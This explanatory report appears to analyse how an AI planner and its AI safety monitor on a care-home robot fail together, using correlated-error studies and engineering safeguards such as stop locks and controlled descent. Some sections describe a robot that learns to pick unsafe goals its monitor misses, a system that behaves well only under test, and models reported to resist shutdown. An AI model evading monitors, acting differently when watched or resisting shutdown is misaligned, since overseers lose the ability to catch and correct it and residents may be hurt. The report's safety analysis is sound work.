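In a *common-cause failure*, one cause defeats two or more safeguards that engineers counted as independent. Two temperature sensors in the tea dispenser give less protection than they seem to, because limescale can coat both.

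Functional safety engineers allow for this with a *beta-factor*, β, which is the share of a part's dangerous failures that also disable its backup. If each of two sensors has a probability p of failing dangerously between inspections, the chance that both fail is roughly

β p + (1 − β)² p²

If each of two sensors fails 1% of the time (p) and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both (β), the figure rises to about 0.06%, with 0.05% from shared causes and 0.009% from independent failures. A third identical sensor would therefore barely help, but a different type of sensor on its own cable might.

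Prather and Keller note that safety functions for the highest risks on industrial robots can qualify at SIL 2 if they have a hardware fault tolerance of 1, meaning they still work after any single fault. A shared cause can defeat this protection by producing two faults at once.

### From 0.1% to 1%

Suppose the care-home robot's planner picks an unsafe goal in 2% of tasks, and a monitor misses 5% of unsafe goals. If their errors are independent, an unsafe goal gets through in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of tasks. At 40 tasks a day, that is once every 25 days on average. If their errors are correlated, so that the monitor misses half of the planner's unsafe goals, one gets through in 1% of tasks, or once every two and a half days.

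The same monitor might miss 5% of the unsafe goals that people wrote to test it, but half of the unsafe goals that the planner chooses.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the general rule for AI models that write and check software. Let b be the chance that the builder makes an error in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses it. The share of errors that get through is

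average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both the planner and the monitor. Suppose one task in ten is hard, perhaps because the resident's tremor is slight. The planner picks an unsafe goal in 11% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones. The monitor misses 41% of unsafe goals in hard tasks and 1% in easy ones. The averages are still 2% and 5%, but an unsafe goal now gets past the monitor in 0.46% of tasks, even though neither model influences the other.

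Ghanem measures dependence by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If the checker is independent of the builder, the ratio is 1. The ratio is 4.6 for the hard and easy tasks and 10 for a monitor that misses half of the planner's errors.

A planner and its monitor can fail together for at least three reasons. They may share training or sensors, the planner may learn to avoid triggering the monitor, or the robot may reason about the people and systems that oversee it.

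### How often AI models fail together

The evidence is strongest for shared training. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of AI agents retail and financial tasks and scored each agent with fixed code. The first three rows of the table come from their experiments, in which one agent passed its work to the next. The last row comes from *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), which tested two classifiers that were not language models.

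| Pair | Failure rates | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Second fails when first does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a Mistral model | 39% and 37% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 92% |
| Mistral model, then a Google model | 38% and 37% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 87% |
| Grok 4.5, then a Mistral model | 1.7% and 5.9% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Two classifiers | 19% and 20% | 3.8% | 13.4% | 69% |

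The Grok row has failure rates close to those in the worked example, and the two agents failed together about 17 times as often as independence predicts. But Grok failed only 33 times, and its bad output may have caused the second agent's failures. The second agent also had its own work to do and wasn't checking Grok's.

Agents passing bad work to each other can't explain all of the dependence. In another arrangement, two copies of the Mistral model worked on the same task without seeing each other's output, and in roughly 84% of the cases where at least one failed, both did. Using a different model for one agent reduced the dependence, but choosing that model from a different company didn't reliably reduce it further.

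*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This matters for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the planner's, because matching errors look like confirmation. The 60% figure can't replace the 5% in the worked example, because it doesn't measure how often a second model is wrong when the first is.

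More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. If these trends continue, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them.

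Redundancy can still be worthwhile when failures are not independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI agents to repeat a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers worked separately from one specification. The agents' 48 programs were run on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, majority voting among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131.

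Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Similarly, if a care home's written rules don't mention tremors, a planner and a monitor that both follow the rules will both approve the handover. Models may also share gaps in their training data. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* points out that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so two models trained on such data may both have learned little about them.

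Shared sensors also make safeguards less independent. If the planner and the monitor use the same camera and its lens is dirty, neither can detect the resident's hands. Ghanem notes that people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer an independent check, so a nurse should look at the resident before she looks at the robot's screen.

None of these experiments measured how often a monitor misses a robot planner's own unsafe goals. Some monitors may do fairly well, since the AI judge in *HazardArena* recognized electrical dangers in actions that the vision-language-action models (VLAs) went ahead with. A monitor is more likely to help when a VLA fails to use knowledge that other models have than when the planner and the monitor both lack that knowledge. Still, for two foundation models with similar training, 1% is a more sensible working assumption than 0.1%.

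Developers could test a monitor's independence without much effort. A planner that picks an unsafe goal in 2% of tasks will pick about 20 in 1,000 simulated tasks. An independent monitor should miss about one of these, compared with about ten for a monitor that misses half.

### A robot that learns to avoid being stopped

Suppose the developers score the robot on deliveries per hour, and it loses a minute whenever the monitor blocks a plan. Training will favor whatever leads to fewer blocks. The robot may learn to choose safer goals, as the developers hope, or unsafe goals of a kind that the monitor misses, and the score can't show which it has learned.

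In the independent version of the worked example, the monitor blocks an unsafe goal in 1.9% of tasks and misses one in 0.1%. If training removes only the goals that the monitor blocks, the alarms stop and the robot appears to staff to need no correction, but an unsafe goal still gets through in 0.1% of tasks. If training instead replaces half of the blocked goals with unsafe goals that the monitor misses, an unsafe goal gets through in 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05% of tasks. In both cases the monitor now misses every unsafe goal that remains, so the 5% miss rate from before training no longer applies.

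The evidence that robots do this is indirect. The simulated hand that fooled its judges shows that training can produce this kind of behavior, but the VLAs in the recent robot tests had no score that a stop could lower, so they had no incentive to avoid one.

Developers can reduce the risk by not penalizing the robot for stops, though a small penalty can also teach it to keep a sensible distance from people. They can also keep a second monitor out of training. If the first monitor's alarms disappear but the second's continue, the robot has probably learned to avoid setting off the first monitor without learning to avoid the danger.

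### A robot that reasons about its overseers

A system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. Its planner and monitor might appear independent in every trial and then fail together afterwards, so miss rates measured in the trials would be unreliable.

There is much less evidence for this than for correlated errors. Some models resisted shutdown in robot tests, but ambiguous instructions may explain that, and the Physical AI Safety Institute knows of no evidence that current language models pursue harmful goals unprompted. Designing a tea robot mainly around this possibility would be hard to justify, but it is still a reason to prefer at least one safeguard that works without the robot's cooperation, particularly if it is cheap.

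### When stopping does harm

Even a fully independent safeguard needs a safe action to take, which for most machines is stopping. Prather and Keller explain that specialized robot standards assume a base that is fixed or stable at rest. But a humanoid may be in a pose it can't hold when its joints are braked and its power is off. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university project, compares a humanoid with braked joints to a standing pendulum that topples over.

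The fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that led to the stop. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its weight is spread evenly over its height, falling flat releases about 530 J, more than 300 times the energy of the permitted blow to the chest.

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans warns that cutting power also leaves a robot unable to catch itself or lower itself under control. He wants robots to slow down, reroute or pause where possible, with emergency stops kept for when nothing gentler will work. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, but the physical effect of cutting power doesn't depend on his commercial interest.

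What the robot is holding matters as much as its balance.

| What the robot is doing | What happens if it simply stops | What a safer response requires |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on a wide wheeled base with empty hands | Usually nothing | Brakes |
| Walking on two legs | It may fall on someone | Power, balance sensors and room to come down |
| Holding hot tea over a resident's lap | The tea stays within her reach, or spills if the grip fails | Moving the cup away and putting it down |
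| Helping a resident out of bed | She is stuck halfway, or falls if the robot lets go | Lowering her gently |

In the last three rows, the robot has to keep acting to become safe. Prather and Keller note that most safety standards don't allow a stop to create new hazards, but a moving humanoid may need extra steps or arm movements to regain its balance, and these could hit someone. The robot's chance of regaining its balance depends on its pose and the floor, so they consider a failure rate per hour a poor measure of how safely it balances.

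They give the example of a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. When somebody enters, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and adopts a pose from which it would fall away from the person. That would work for someone walking past, but it is harder during a handover, when the resident is inside the zone and the robot has to reach towards her.

### What each engineering reply removes

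A monitor with its own camera, computer and power supply can keep working when the planner's camera is dirty or its computer crashes. But if the monitor and planner learned from similar data, both may fail to recognize the same danger, even when the monitor's camera shows it clearly.

**Simple checks that don't learn** remove the dependence that comes from shared training, for the hazards they cover. Ghanem makes the same point about fixed software checks. A thermometer wired to a gripper lock shares no training data with the planner, and no argument in the planner's text can change its reading. It also still works if the robot learns to avoid the AI monitor or reasons about it, as long as the robot can't alter the device or its settings.

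The lock covers only some hazards. If hot liquids account for 60% of the unsafe goals that get past the monitor, a reliable lock reduces the 1% in the worked example to 0.4%. The remaining 0.4% involves pills, knives and other hazards the lock can't detect. The engineers who design the lock may also have worked from the same incomplete specification as the developers who trained the robot.

**Controlled descent**, in which the robot lowers itself instead of falling, gives the safeguard a safer action but removes none of the three dependences. It may also add one, because the robot needs working joints, power and balance control to come down safely. If the fault that made the stop necessary is in one of these, the descent may fail.

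The RPTU project plans to use VLAs to choose safe behavior, and to run them on the same embedded computer that detects people. It aims for hardware that can be certified to SIL 3 and PL e. Those levels would limit how often the computer fails dangerously, but they wouldn't measure how often a VLA misjudges a situation. The project's planned safety case would have to address those misjudgments separately.

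Independence therefore trades off against the ability to respond safely. A thermometer and a lock are easy to keep separate from the robot's AI, but they can't lower a resident back into bed. A system that can do that needs information about her body, the robot's balance and the room, and will probably share sensors or training with the robot it supervises.

A care home that only wants help with drinks can avoid most of this problem by choosing a robot with a wide wheeled base and having it put a lidded cup on the table for the resident to pick up. If a safeguard then cuts the power, the robot stays upright and the cup stays on the table.
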